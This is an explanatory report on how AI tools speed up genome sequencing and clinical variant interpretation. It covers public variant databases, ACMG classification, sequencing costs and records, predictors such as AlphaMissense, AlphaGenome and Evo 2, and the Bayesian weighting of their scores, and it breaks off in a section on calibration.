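# Dual-use risk from AI tools that make genome sequencing and clinical variant interpretation fast and cheap

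## How is a genome read and interpreted, and what does dual use mean?

Genome sequencing determines the order of the DNA letters in an organism's genetic material. Doctors use it mainly to find the cause of a rare disease or the mutations that drive a tumour. Any two people's genomes differ at millions of places, so someone must also judge whether one of those differences explains the patient's illness. Geneticists call a difference from the reference sequence a variant, and they call this judgement variant interpretation.

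AI systems now help read and interpret genomes, and both steps have become faster and cheaper. This could greatly benefit people with undiagnosed diseases, but the same tools could expose or harm the people whose genomes they read. Bacteria and viruses also carry their instructions in DNA or its close relative RNA, so some biosecurity specialists worry that AI tools for biology could help someone build a weapon. Whether that worry applies to tools for reading patients' genomes, or only to other tools that people often mention alongside them, depends on what each tool does.

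### From a blood sample to a short list

The human genome is about 3.2 billion letters long, and only about 1.5% of it codes for proteins. Bagger, Borgwardt and colleagues (2024), in *Whole genome sequencing in clinical practice*, follow a patient's sample through the steps in use at a Copenhagen university hospital. The laboratory extracts DNA from blood and breaks it into fragments, because the most common machines read fewer than 300 letters at a stretch. The machine reads millions of fragments in parallel, recording a coloured flash of light for each letter. (Other machines read stretches of 10,000 letters or far more. They cope better with repetitive regions and large rearrangements, and many laboratories keep both kinds.)

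The sequencer produces many short strings of DNA letters, with no record of where in the genome each one belongs. Software puts them in order by finding the place in a reference genome where each string fits best. About 30 overlapping strings cover a typical position, so a single misread letter has little effect. A second program then lists every place where the patient differs from the reference, a step called variant calling. This process reduces about 30 gigabytes of raw data to a list of about one gigabyte.

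That list has about five million entries, nearly all harmless, and is too long to go through by hand. The figures below are Bagger and colleagues' averages for six patients with rare diseases.

| Filtering step | Variants left |
|---|---|
| Complete list | just over 5 million |
| Remove unreliable readings and variants that more than about 2% of chromosomes in the population carry | about 500,000 |
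| Remove variants common among Danes | about 200,000 |
| Keep only those in or right beside protein-coding stretches | about 2,400 |
| Remove those already judged benign or with low predicted impact | about 1,500 |

On average, only 67 of the final 1,500 variants were already listed in one of two large databases of disease variants. A typical patient had one variant classed as clearly disease-causing. Often that variant was recessive, meaning it is harmless unless both copies of the gene are faulty, and had no obvious connection to the patient's illness.

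The number of variants left to examine depends on the filters. The patients in *Whole genomic approach in mutation discovery of infantile spasms patients* (2022) started with 4.61 million variants each and still had about 100,000 after a much stricter frequency filter. Restricting the search to genes with a known link to disease reduced that to about 6,800. Testing the parents as well helps most. Bagger and colleagues write that a specialist who can compare all three genomes usually has to examine only 10 to 30 variants. Another way to shorten the list is to look only at genes that match the patient's symptoms. *A genomic strategy for precision medicine in rare diseases* (2025), which tested a large panel of genes rather than the whole genome, combined this with some further filters and was left with between 0 and 11 variants.

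Each filter risks removing the variant being sought. For example, discarding all variants far from the coding regions makes the list manageable, but it also discards the relevant one if it lies there.

A specialist then reviews the remaining variants, often with the treating doctor or a panel of clinicians, and writes the report. If the review finds nothing, the laboratory can keep the data and analyze it again later, which geneticists call reanalysis. Researchers find about 250 new disease genes a year, so reanalysis can find an answer that the first analysis missed. But when data is kept for reuse, a mix-up between two patients' tubes can do harm for years. From their own experience, Bagger and colleagues estimate that mix-ups affect roughly one in 3,000 samples, and they recommend checking a second sample from every patient.

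### The shared databases

No laboratory sees enough patients to interpret variants from its own records alone. To tell whether a variant is common, it needs the genomes of many other people, and the standard source is the Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD). The version analysed in *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans* (2025) covers 807,162 people. Frequency matters because a variant that one person in fifty carries can hardly be the cause of a severe disease that affects one child in ten thousand. This reasoning works only if the database contains few sick people, and according to *SCN9A should not be considered an epilepsy gene* (2025), gnomAD includes few people with severe childhood disease and few of their close relatives. Disease-causing variants are therefore scarce in it. Only 30% of those on record appear in gnomAD, nearly all at frequencies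 below 0.01%.

ClinVar is a free public archive run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). Unlike gnomAD, which holds variant frequencies, it holds laboratories' judgments about variants. A laboratory that has classified a variant can submit its classification and the evidence for it. In July 2026, the home page of NCBI's *ClinVar* listed 4,530,732 variants from 3,441 submitters in 97 countries. The US National Institutes of Health, NCBI's parent body, does not verify submissions. NCBI's *What is ClinVar?* explains that the archive shows conflicting classifications side by side without reaching its own conclusion, and that clinical laboratories both submit to ClinVar and consult it when they classify new cases. This lets laboratories share knowledge quickly, but an early mistake could spread the same way.

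### Five classes, and a crowded middle

Most laboratories classify variants using a 2015 guideline from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), which wrote it with another professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology. The guideline sets out 28 types of evidence and rules for combining them. The evidence includes how common the variant is, whether relatives who carry it also have the disease, how it affects the protein in laboratory experiments, and scores from variant-effect predictors, which are models that estimate how likely a variant is to disturb a gene or protein. A variant is judged more likely to be harmful if it appears in a sick child but in neither parent, and less likely if healthy adults carry it in both copies of the gene.

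The result is one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic, where pathogenic means disease-causing. "Likely" means more than 90% certainty, which the guideline's drafters called a "common, albeit arbitrary, definition", according to *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* (2019). "Pathogenic" alone means above 99%, according to *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* (2024), and only the two pathogenic classes should lead to a diagnosis, a treatment or tests for relatives. Variants with a 10% to 90% probability of being pathogenic are classed as of uncertain significance, so this class includes both variants that are almost certainly harmless and variants that probably are not.

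The size of that middle class depends on what one counts. It made up almost a third of the filtered variants of the Copenhagen patients, and it makes up more than half of the variants in ClinVar. *Variants by significance*, a June 2025 tally by the search tool ClinVar Miner, lists 1,980,584 of 3,591,080 variants as having at least one submission that classifies them as uncertain. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Exploring Applications of AI in Genomics and Precision Health* (2026), Kyle Farh of the sequencing company Illumina gave a figure of more than 99%, but Farh seems to have been counting all human variants, the great majority of which no one has ever tried to classify. A more useful figure for patients is probably the share of test reports that include an uncertain variant, which is about a third for tests of many genes, according to *Points to consider for the reporting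 of variants of uncertain significance*, an ACMG statement by Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026).

Many results are uncertain mainly because the variants are rare. According to the *SCN9A* paper, everyone carries about 200 very rare variants in coding DNA, plus about 27 that gnomAD does not contain. Finding an unknown variant in a sick person is therefore weak evidence that it caused the disease, since a healthy person would have some too. A second and third patient with the same variant and the same disease would settle the matter, but such patients often do not exist. In ClinVar, 78% of the variants come from a single laboratory, which Mighton and colleagues take as a sign that most of them have turned up in only one person. People whose ancestry is poorly represented in the databases get more uncertain results, because a variant that is common in their population can look rare.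 Testing more genes also produces more uncertain results, because each additional gene brings its own unknown variants.

The threshold also affects how many variants are classed as uncertain. In an interview in The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*, Yuya Kobayashi of the testing company Invitae described a study of how the company's classifications of two million variants changed over eight years. When Invitae had called a variant likely benign or likely pathogenic, later data confirmed the call 99.9% of the time. Nine in ten of its uncertain variants have stayed uncertain. Invitae was evaluating its own system, but if the 99.9% figure is even roughly right, laboratories demand far more certainty than the 90% in the guideline, and some variants now classed as uncertain would already meet the guideline's threshold.

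Mighton and colleagues put the share of reclassified uncertain variants that shift towards benign at 75% to 95%. *AI in Variant Analysis* (2026) warns that some non-specialists mistake an uncertain result for a normal one, while others mistake it for a diagnosis. Laboratories differ over whether patients should see these results. Bagger and colleagues write that the final report generally lists only pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants. The ACMG statement recommends reporting uncertain variants to people with symptoms if the gene fits those symptoms, because relatives cannot come forward for tests that might resolve a variant if nobody has told the family about it. It generally advises against reporting them to healthy people in screening programmes.

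A planned revision would replace the 2015 rules with a points system and split the middle class, "uncertain significance", into low, mid and high. Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues were still testing the draft in March 2026 (*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*).

### Dual use

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A great deal of ordinary biology fits this definition, so biosecurity policy has a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, for peaceful work that someone could turn to harm with little or no modification. Calling a tool dual-use does not establish how likely or how severe the harm would be, and most of the disagreement is about those two questions. The World Health Organization observes in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers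 may not fully recognise when their work has dual-use potential.

Public debate about AI and DNA often confuses three different activities.

Reading DNA starts with a physical sample from an existing person or organism and ends with a text file. It creates only information about them. In the Copenhagen laboratory, every step up to the list of five million variants is reading.

Prediction uses a genetic sequence to estimate the effect of a change, for instance that it would probably disable a certain protein. Variant-effect predictors make these estimates, and the clinical use of AI in genetics consists largely of them.

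Designing and making DNA is the reverse of reading it. A biological design tool proposes a new or altered protein, gene or genome, but its output is only text. Making the DNA requires chemical synthesis, usually by a company that produces DNA to order, and getting from a piece of DNA to a working organism takes much more work. Sequencing machines do none of this, so reading genomes faster does not make a hospital better at building them.

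Reading is therefore clearly separate from making, but predicting and designing overlap because some models do both. *AI in Variant Analysis* lists AlphaMissense and Evo 2 among the tools that predict what a variant does. AlphaMissense only scores changes in human proteins. Evo 2 is a genomic language model, trained on large amounts of DNA sequence, and can both score existing sequences and write new ones. The paper that introduced it has both "modelling" and "design" in its title. A rule for "AI that works on genomes" would cover both models, although they raise quite different concerns.

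### Agents, toolkits and access

All of these programs once needed a trained person to run them. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, using software and databases. A biology toolkit is a package of instructions, software and database connections that lets an agent do biological analyses. With a suitable toolkit, an agent could take a patient's variant file, look up each entry in ClinVar and gnomAD, run a predictor on the rest and draft a ranked list for the geneticist.

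Open access here means that a tool is available to anyone without vetting, whether as free software, a public service or downloadable model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In publishing, it means that papers are free to read. Once people have downloaded the software or weights, the developer cannot take them back.

Managed access, which AI companies often call trusted access, means release only to vetted users or institutions. Genetics has long had a similar practice for sensitive data. All of Us, a large American research programme, offers a public browser for looking up variants but opens its full dataset only to researchers at approved institutions. In *gnomAD v5 and All of Us*, a thread on gnomAD's discussion forum, one researcher said that their institution had no plans to join the approved list and that the browser was unsuitable for bulk queries. The researcher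 asked when gnomAD, which anyone can download, would include the All of Us data.

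## How fast and cheap has genome sequencing become, and what did AI contribute?

The fastest laboratories can now turn a patient's DNA into a list of variants in about four hours, and the sequencing itself costs a few hundred dollars or less. The first human genome took years and cost at least half a billion dollars. Most of this improvement came from better chemistry and machines. AI has mainly helped to analyse the data, and has done little to shorten the laboratory work before analysis or the paperwork for a clinical test.

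### The four-hour genome

In October 2025, Boston Children's Hospital, Broad Clinical Labs and the healthcare company Roche published a pilot study of same-day sequencing, *Toward Same-Day Genome Sequencing in the Critical Care Setting* (Wojcik, Larkin, Cipicchio and colleagues, 2025). The team sequenced 15 genomes over three weeks on a prototype Roche machine. Three were copies of a standard reference sample, five came from patients whose results the team already knew, and seven came from infants in newborn intensive care.

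The team took an average of 4 hours 4 minutes to get from purified DNA to a list of variants, with runs ranging from 3 hours 57 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes. The same three organisations hold the official speed record of 3 hours 58 minutes 59 seconds, which Guinness World Records' *Fastest DNA sequencing technique* dates to 15 September 2025. They set it with a reference sample rather than a patient's blood. A Stanford University team set the earlier record of 5 hours 2 minutes in 2022, as Laura Tran reported in The Scientist.

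According to Roche, the new record covered the time from library preparation, which makes DNA fragments readable by the machine, until the software had written the variant file. It excluded extracting the DNA beforehand and interpreting the variants afterwards. Doctors need the interpreted report, which took longer. When blood reached the laboratory by 7 a.m., the report was ready between 2 p.m. and 4:30 p.m. the same day, and the fastest took 6 hours 47 minutes from the sample's arrival. Existing rapid tests are far slower, taking at least two days and more often over five, according to the Broad Institute's *Broad Clinical Labs sets new GUINNESS WORLD RECORDS™ title*.

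The average times that Wojcik and colleagues give for each stage add up to about 4 hours 26 minutes.

| Stage | Average minutes |
|---|---|
| Extract DNA from the sample | 27 |
| Prepare the DNA for the machine | 105 |
| Copy it into a longer molecule that is easier to read | 89 |
| Read that molecule and convert the signal into letters | 21 |
| Align the reads and list the variants | 24 |

Sequencing found a genetic explanation for two of the seven infants. One, who had several anomalies, carried a rearrangement between chromosomes 10 and 14. The other had seizures and carried a disease-causing variant in the gene KCNQ2, which points to a form of epilepsy that responds to a known class of drugs. A certified clinical laboratory tested all seven infants in parallel and confirmed every result.

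The pilot did not test whether faster answers change treatment. The team did not return its results to the infants' doctors, and all seven infants already had appropriate care plans. Seven patients are too few to show how often the method misses a variant or reports a false one. The laboratory handled only one or two genomes a day, so the Broad Institute's suggestion that it could keep pace with a busy intensive care unit is a projection. The team also did not sequence the infants' parents for comparison. More than half of the letter's authors work for Roche, which also contributed in-kind funding.

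Roche put the machine on sale in June 2026 as the Axelios 1, for research use only (Roche, 2026). By the end of September, a national genome centre in Barcelona had installed one (CNAG, 2026).

### The falling cost of a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that sequencing the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The often quoted figure of $2.7 billion is American spending on the whole Human Genome Project, which also paid for technology development, mapping, ethics research and work on other species. NHGRI estimates that a second genome of the same quality would have cost about $50 million in 2003.

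From 2001 to 2022, NHGRI tracked costs at the large sequencing centres it funded. These figures come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, which gives the full series.

| Date | Estimated cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | $3.1 million |
| January 2012 | $7,666 |
| January 2015 | $3,970 |
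| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

The cost fell about 13-fold in the first six years, more than 900-fold in the next four, and about 14-fold in the ten years after that.

These costs are calculated, because the centres sequenced few whole human genomes for much of the period. NHGRI took what the centres spent per million letters and scaled it to a genome of three billion letters, allowing for the number of times a machine must read each position. That number rose from 6 to 30 as newer machines produced shorter reads, so the cost per letter fell even further than the cost per genome, by more than 800,000-fold.

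For later years the available figures are mostly manufacturers' prices. In February 2026, Element Biosciences announced a machine that reads a genome for $100, half the price on Illumina's NovaSeq, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune article quoted by Human Progress (2026). In October, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome. These prices can't be compared directly with NHGRI's series to show a ninefold fall since 2022, because NHGRI counted staff, equipment and overheads, and a manufacturer's headline price often covers much less. The "$1,000 genome" of the 2010s, for example, meant $1,000 of chemical reagents, according to Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs*.

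Headline prices also depend on the laboratory filling the machine. *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026), a post on the sequencing-industry blog Omics! Omics!, reports that Roche charges $2,400 for the supplies for a run, or $150 a genome if 16 genomes share it. Roche offers no special price for rapid tests, so a hospital that runs one sick infant's sample alone would apparently pay the full $2,400. The blog also reports that preparing samples for Roche's standard high-accuracy method takes about nine hours, compared with less than two in the pilot, so the cheap genome is not the same product as the four-hour genome.

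Consumers pay a little more than laboratories do. A Sequencing.com customer paid $399 in January 2026, according to max.pm's *My review of Sequencing.com* (2026), and Human Longevity (2026) began selling whole-genome sequencing to the public for $599 in August.

These prices do not cover the full cost of a clinical diagnosis. NHGRI's figures exclude quality control, alignment, variant calling and interpretation, which make up most of the work between the raw reads and an answer. Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out that clinical standards are also considerably higher than research standards. Cancer laboratories may read each position more than 90 times, while the cost series assumes 30, and they often sequence healthy tissue from the same patient for comparison. For a child with a rare disease, a laboratory may sequence the parents too. The cost of a diagnosis also includes the specialist's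 review, any confirmatory test, the report and the conversation with the family. If the price of raw sequence drops from $200 to $60 per genome, a family of three saves $420, regardless of what the rest of the work costs.

### What deserves the credit

The steepest fall in cost began in 2008, when NHGRI's centres switched to a new kind of machine. The old machines separated DNA fragments in thin tubes and read 500 to 600 letters of each, while the new ones read much shorter fragments but enormous numbers of them at once. The next sharp drop came in 2015 with Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute the gain to running many instruments in parallel, with largely unchanged chemistry.

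AI contributed little to this fall in cost. When Google released DeepVariant, a widely used neural network for finding variants, in December 2017, sequencing a genome already cost about $1,000, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2001 figure. NHGRI's calculation also excludes variant calling, so a better variant caller could not have lowered the figure directly. The calculation does include the software that converts raw signals into DNA letters, but the Illumina machines behind most of the later data produce fairly clean light signals that can be decoded without a neural network.

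Neural networks matter more in nanopore sequencing, which Stanford used to set its 2022 record. A nanopore machine pulls a strand of DNA through a tiny hole and measures the changes in electric current. Several neighbouring letters affect the current at once, so the signal is hard to decode. Neural networks have made the results much more accurate, which makes the machines far more useful in a clinic.

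Roche tackled the same difficulty with chemistry. Its method, sequencing by expansion, copies the DNA into a substitute molecule fifty times as long, which Roche calls an Xpandomer. The letters are then far enough apart to give clear, separate signals as the molecule passes through the pore. A reusable chip with millions of pores reads many molecules at once. Neural networks may still interpret the signals, but the chemistry has made that task easier. Much of the improvement on the 2022 record therefore probably came from chemistry and chip design.

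Faster computing also accounts for some of the speedup. The max.pm reviewer needed about ten hours on an ordinary desktop computer to produce a detailed variant file with a standard program, while variant calling in the pilot took less than half an hour. The comparison is rough because the data and output files differed. Wojcik and colleagues describe accelerated processing that aligned the reads while the sequencer was still producing them and began calling variants as soon as alignment finished. This speed is not evidence of AI, since a conventional statistical program also finishes sooner on a faster computer.

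DeepVariant itself mainly improves accuracy. It turns the reads that overlap a position into something like an image, and a neural network predicts whether the patient has the variant on neither, one or both copies of the chromosome. Better accuracy can save specialists time even if the program is no faster, because they have fewer false variants to check. Roche's new machine supports DeepVariant, but Wojcik and colleagues do not say in their letter which variant caller they used.

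Language models came last, and their contribution is the hardest to measure. A genome analysis uses several programs, and someone has to write the code that connects them, fix it when it fails and look up the results in databases. AI agents can now do much of this. The AI company Anthropic offers Claude Science, a research workbench set up for genomics and connected to more than 60 scientific databases. While one agent runs the analysis, another checks the output for wrong citations, untraceable numbers and figures that do not match the code.

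Researchers have begun to test such skills on real data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduced 99 questions, written by domain experts, that a model must answer by analysing datasets, installing extra software if needed (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research*). A good score would show that a model can carry out an unfamiliar analysis, but not how much time a hospital saves, because a hospital laboratory writes and validates its analysis code once and then runs it unchanged on every patient.

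Language models probably help people most when they have no bioinformatician to ask. The max.pm reviewer, a self-described scientist and "biohacker", compared their own variants with ClinVar and found more than a dozen labelled pathogenic. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and their own knowledge to check each one against the raw data. Some were sequencing errors, which can arise when the software confuses a gene with a near-identical sequence elsewhere in the genome. Others were real but harmless in a single copy, or mislabelled in the database. None needed treatment. A few years ago, the same exercise would have required much more programming skill, though this is one person's account and no geneticist checked it.

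### What remains slow or costly

Sample handling (extraction, preparation and copying) took 221 of the pilot's 266 minutes. Even if reading and analysis had taken no time, the variant list would have arrived only 45 minutes sooner. Manufacturers are trying to shorten preparation, again mostly through chemistry and robotics. In February 2026, Illumina (2026) launched a product that eliminates the traditional preparation step and needs about ten minutes of hands-on work for 16 genomes a day. Roche says standard laboratory robots can do its nine-hour preparation overnight.

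Transport and queues can add far more time. The max.pm reviewer, who lives in Australia, waited 53 days from order to data. The kit and the sample spent 33 of those days in the post or at the reviewer's home, and the sample then waited nine more before the company reported that DNA extraction was under way. Hospitals avoid the international post, but their laboratories also have a reason to wait, because a sequencing machine is cheapest per sample when it is full. Wojcik and colleagues say the main barrier to same-day testing is the lack of affordable methods for running one or a few samples on demand.

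Specialist time is the next constraint. In the pilot's fastest case, the laboratory and computing stages in the table account for all but roughly two hours and twenty minutes of the time before the report. A team that was expecting the sample presumably spent most of that remaining time on interpretation and writing. An ordinary genetics service has a backlog, and cheaper sequencing adds to it because each additional genome brings more variants to review. AI could save the most time on this review, provided that its judgements are reliable.

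Confirming a result also takes time. The pilot was research, so doctors could not base a diagnosis on it and had to rely on the certified laboratory's slower test. Before a hospital uses a new machine for patient care, it must show that the machine's results are accurate enough. Roche does not yet sell Axelios 1 for diagnosis.

Finally, American insurers often require approval before a laboratory starts an expensive genetic test, and they may ask for more documents or refuse to pay. For a patient outside intensive care, approval can take longer than the sequencing. The pilot did not need insurer approval because the hospital, a federal grant and Roche supported the work.

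## How do AI systems interpret genetic variants, and how reliable are they?

Three kinds of AI system can now help specialists review a patient's genetic variants. Variant-effect predictors score one variant at a time. Ranking programs combine such scores with the patient's symptoms to produce a shortlist. Language-model agents search databases and papers for evidence and draft a classification. The best of these systems often rank the variant responsible for the patient's condition at or near the top, but none is accurate enough to make a diagnosis alone. Language models also sometimes present invented evidence as fact.

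### Scoring a single variant

Laboratories have tested only a small fraction of all possible variants, so predictors learn from indirect clues. One is whether different species share the same DNA letter at a position. If humans, mice and chickens all do, changes there were probably harmful and died out. Another is how common a variant is in the general population. Some models also learn from laboratory measurements of cells, such as which genes are active in the liver.

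Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, released in 2023, scores missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another. It is still among the most accurate models for that task, but it cannot score variants outside protein-coding regions.

Variant scores are not always comparable between genes. popEVE, a model from Harvard Medical School and its collaborators, places variants from different genes on a single scale of severity. According to Harvard Medical School, it can distinguish variants that lead to death in childhood from those that lead to death in adulthood, and it identified more than 100 new alterations that cause undiagnosed rare diseases. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* more cautiously calls these "gene candidates" and says popEVE needs further checks before clinics adopt it widely.

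Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built AlphaGenome to interpret variants in non-coding DNA. It takes in a stretch of one million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, including how active each gene is and where the cell cuts and rejoins the gene's RNA copy (splicing). It scores a variant by comparing its predictions with and without the change. It might predict, for example, that a variant makes a gene less active in the brain, but a geneticist must still work out whether that could cause the patient's illness. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports that the model matched or beat the best rival in 25 of 26 tests of variant-effect prediction.

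A successor, AlphaGenome 2, also takes the tissue or cell type of interest as input, because a variant may matter in one kind of cell and have no effect in another. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues tested it on variants known to change gene activity in particular cell types. At a threshold where 90% of its picks were right, AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many of these variants as earlier models did.

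Genomic language models need no laboratory measurements. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, learned to predict DNA letters from what the Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes as genomes across all domains of life. It can therefore estimate how probable any sequence is. *New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families* sets out how researchers use this to score a human variant. They take a window of 8,000 letters around the variant, make one copy with the variant and one without, and calculate:

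score = log P(sequence with the variant) − log P(reference sequence)

They repeat this for the opposite DNA strand and average the results. A strongly negative score means the variant makes the sequence look less like DNA found in nature, which suggests it is harmful. Evo 2 needs no examples of disease-causing variants to do this.

A newer genomic language model, GPN-Star, uses evolution more directly. In *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026) gave the model the same stretch of DNA from many species, aligned letter by letter, along with the species' family tree, and trained it to fill in hidden letters. If nearly every related species has a G at some position, the model gives a T there a low probability. The researchers then corrected for how often different mutations arise, because one that arises often can look harmless for that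 reason alone.

GPN-Star needs far less computing power than Evo 2 because it receives the evolutionary comparison as input. Ye and colleagues trained its largest versions for several days on eight graphics processors, while training Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 newer ones. Ye and colleagues also trained separate versions on vertebrates, mammals and primates. The vertebrate version was generally best for variants that alter proteins, and the mammal version for non-coding variants that cause disease, perhaps because the DNA that controls genes evolves faster than proteins do.

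### The AlphaGenome Atlas

On 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome's predictions for every possible single-letter change in the human genome, about nine billion. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes a free website for academic research where geneticists can look up a variant without running the model. AlphaGenome's programming interface required users to write code. About 9,000 researchers had used it, according to Agentpedia's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), a guide that draws on the project's technical preprint.

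The Atlas gives each variant a single number, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. It combines AlphaGenome's predictions with AlphaMissense, measures of how little a position has changed during evolution, and facts such as whether the variant cuts a protein short. The developers trained it to distinguish variants with a population frequency above 0.1% from rarer ones, on the assumption that harmful variants tend to stay rare. A score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10% of predictions and a score of 20 in the top 1%. These are ranks, so a score of 20 does not mean a 99% chance of disease. The Atlas also breaks each score into 18 components, so a user can see whether it comes mainly from, say, splicing or evolutionary conservation.

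Google's main clinical example is a variant in DNM1, a gene strongly linked to a severe childhood epilepsy. Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and colleagues at the Broad Institute used the AVI score to look for variants that earlier research had overlooked. The underlying predictions indicated that the variant created a false splice site, which would make the protein abnormally long. Experiments supported the prediction and found nearby variants with similar effects. The example shows how a predictor can help researchers by giving them a specific explanation to test in the laboratory. However, it is a single success that Google chose to publicise, so it cannot show how often the Atlas leads researchers to the wrong variant.

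The scores also help researchers find real effects among the many harmless variants in large populations. In data from more than 54,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter found 22% more non-coding associations by grouping variants according to the Atlas's predictions. In a different test, Ye and colleagues added GPN-Star's scores to an existing method for linking genes to traits, and the average number of genes found rose by about 5%, from 383 to 402.

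### How accurate are the scores?

Developers usually test a predictor on variants that experts have already classified. A common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged variants that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful variants that the model flags. A perfect model scores 1. Agentpedia gives these results for the AVI score on ClinVar variants.

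| Where the variant lies or what it does | AVI | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a protein | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star) |
| Lies in an intron, a non-coding stretch inside a gene | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star) |
| Changes coding DNA but leaves the protein the same | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD, an older combined score) |
| Lies in the untranslated end of a gene | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star) |
| Lies in the untranslated start of a gene | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star) |

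Results can't be compared across rows, because the measure also depends on the share of test variants that are harmful. Within each row, the AVI score improves most on other tools for variants that don't alter proteins, where older tools were weak. The gain is small for protein-altering variants, which account for most diagnoses today.

Ye and colleagues found that AlphaGenome did less well by itself. On non-coding disease variants from two expert catalogues, it and similar models did substantially worse than GPN-Star, and worse than much older measures of evolutionary change. The two results are compatible. AlphaGenome predicts whether a variant changes what happens in a cell, but many such changes do no harm, and evolutionary data provide evidence about which ones matter. The AVI score uses both kinds of information.

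Evo 2's raw scores have been weaker. Ye and colleagues found them of limited value for identifying the non-coding variants that influence common traits. *Beyond the Black Box* compared several predictors on 39 variants in ACVRL1, a gene whose variants can cause a blood vessel disease. It measured the chance that each model ranks a random harmful variant above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. AlphaMissense scored 0.935, the older predictor REVEL 0.828 and Evo 2 0.708. The comparison used a small sample from one gene and a smaller version of Evo 2. Developers can get better predictions from Evo 2 by training a small classifier on its internal representations, as the AI company Goodfire does in *evee explaining genetic variants*.

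High scores on ClinVar can be misleading when the model and the database share information. AlphaMissense learned from how common variants are in the population, and laboratories use the same frequencies when they classify variants for ClinVar. When Ye and colleagues adjusted GPN-Star's scores with population frequencies from gnomAD, its ClinVar results came close to AlphaMissense's. On another test, which used missense variants that probably influence traits in UK Biobank, GPN-Star did substantially better than AlphaMissense. Some of AlphaMissense's lead on ClinVar therefore probably comes from the shared frequencies, but not all of it, because AlphaMissense also did very well against laboratory experiments that measured the effects of protein changes directly.

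Peter Koo of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called AlphaGenome "an engineering marvel", but he and other outside experts cautioned that much work remains (Zimmer, 2026). AlphaGenome can miss real effects, according to Scientific American, so a low score does not show that a variant is harmless. Google states that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for any clinical use.

### How a score enters a diagnosis

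A laboratory that uses a predictor has to decide how much weight to give its score. The 2015 ACMG guideline allowed predictors to count only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest level, because the tools of the time were not very accurate. ClinGen, a consortium that sets standards for judging genes and variants, later concluded that well-tested predictors could count as stronger evidence.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the Bayesian form of the guideline, which Sean Tavtigian and colleagues published in 2018. It starts with a prior, the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence, usually set at 0.10. Each piece of evidence then has odds, and odds of 4.33 mean that it appears 4.33 times as often for pathogenic variants as for benign ones.

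| Strength of evidence | Odds |
|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 4.33 |
| Strong | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 350 |

Each level is the square of the one before it, apart from rounding. To combine several pieces of evidence, the laboratory multiplies their odds and puts the product into this formula:

posterior = (odds × prior) / (odds × prior + 1 − prior)

Suppose a sick child has a variant that neither parent carries (strong evidence that it is pathogenic) and that is absent from gnomAD (supporting evidence). The combined odds are 18.7 × 2.08, or 38.9. With a prior probability of 0.10, the posterior probability is 3.89 / (3.89 + 0.90), or about 0.81. This is below the 0.90 needed for "likely pathogenic", so the variant remains of uncertain significance.

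If an AI predictor gives the variant a high score and the laboratory counts that score as moderate evidence, the odds rise to about 168 and the posterior to about 0.95. This moves the variant from uncertain to likely pathogenic, a result doctors can act on. If the laboratory counted the score as supporting evidence instead, the posterior would be almost exactly 0.90, the threshold for likely pathogenic.

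This calculation depends on the score being well calibrated, meaning that the odds the laboratory assigns to it match how often such scores occur in pathogenic variants relative to benign ones. If benign variants in this child's gene get high scores as often as pathogenic ones, the score carries no information, and the true probability is still 0.81. Of 100 variants reported with this evidence, about 19 would then be harmless, rather than the five or so that the laboratory calculated.

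The formula also limits how far a predictor's score alone can raise the probability that a variant is pathogenic. From a starting probability of 0.10, a moderate score raises it to about 0.32, and a strong score raises it to only 0.68.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and a predictor's score may not be independent of the other evidence. In the example, the laboratory has already counted the variant's absence from gnomAD. AlphaMissense and the Atlas were both trained partly on population frequencies, so adding a score from either may count some of the same information twice. If it does, the true probability is lower than 0.95, by an amount that depends on the model and the gene.

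### One calibration for thousands of genes

Researchers calibrate a predictor by checking the scores it gives to variants that experts have already classified as pathogenic or benign. Few genes have enough classified variants for separate calibration, so ClinGen pooled variants from across the genome and applied the same score thresholds to every gene.

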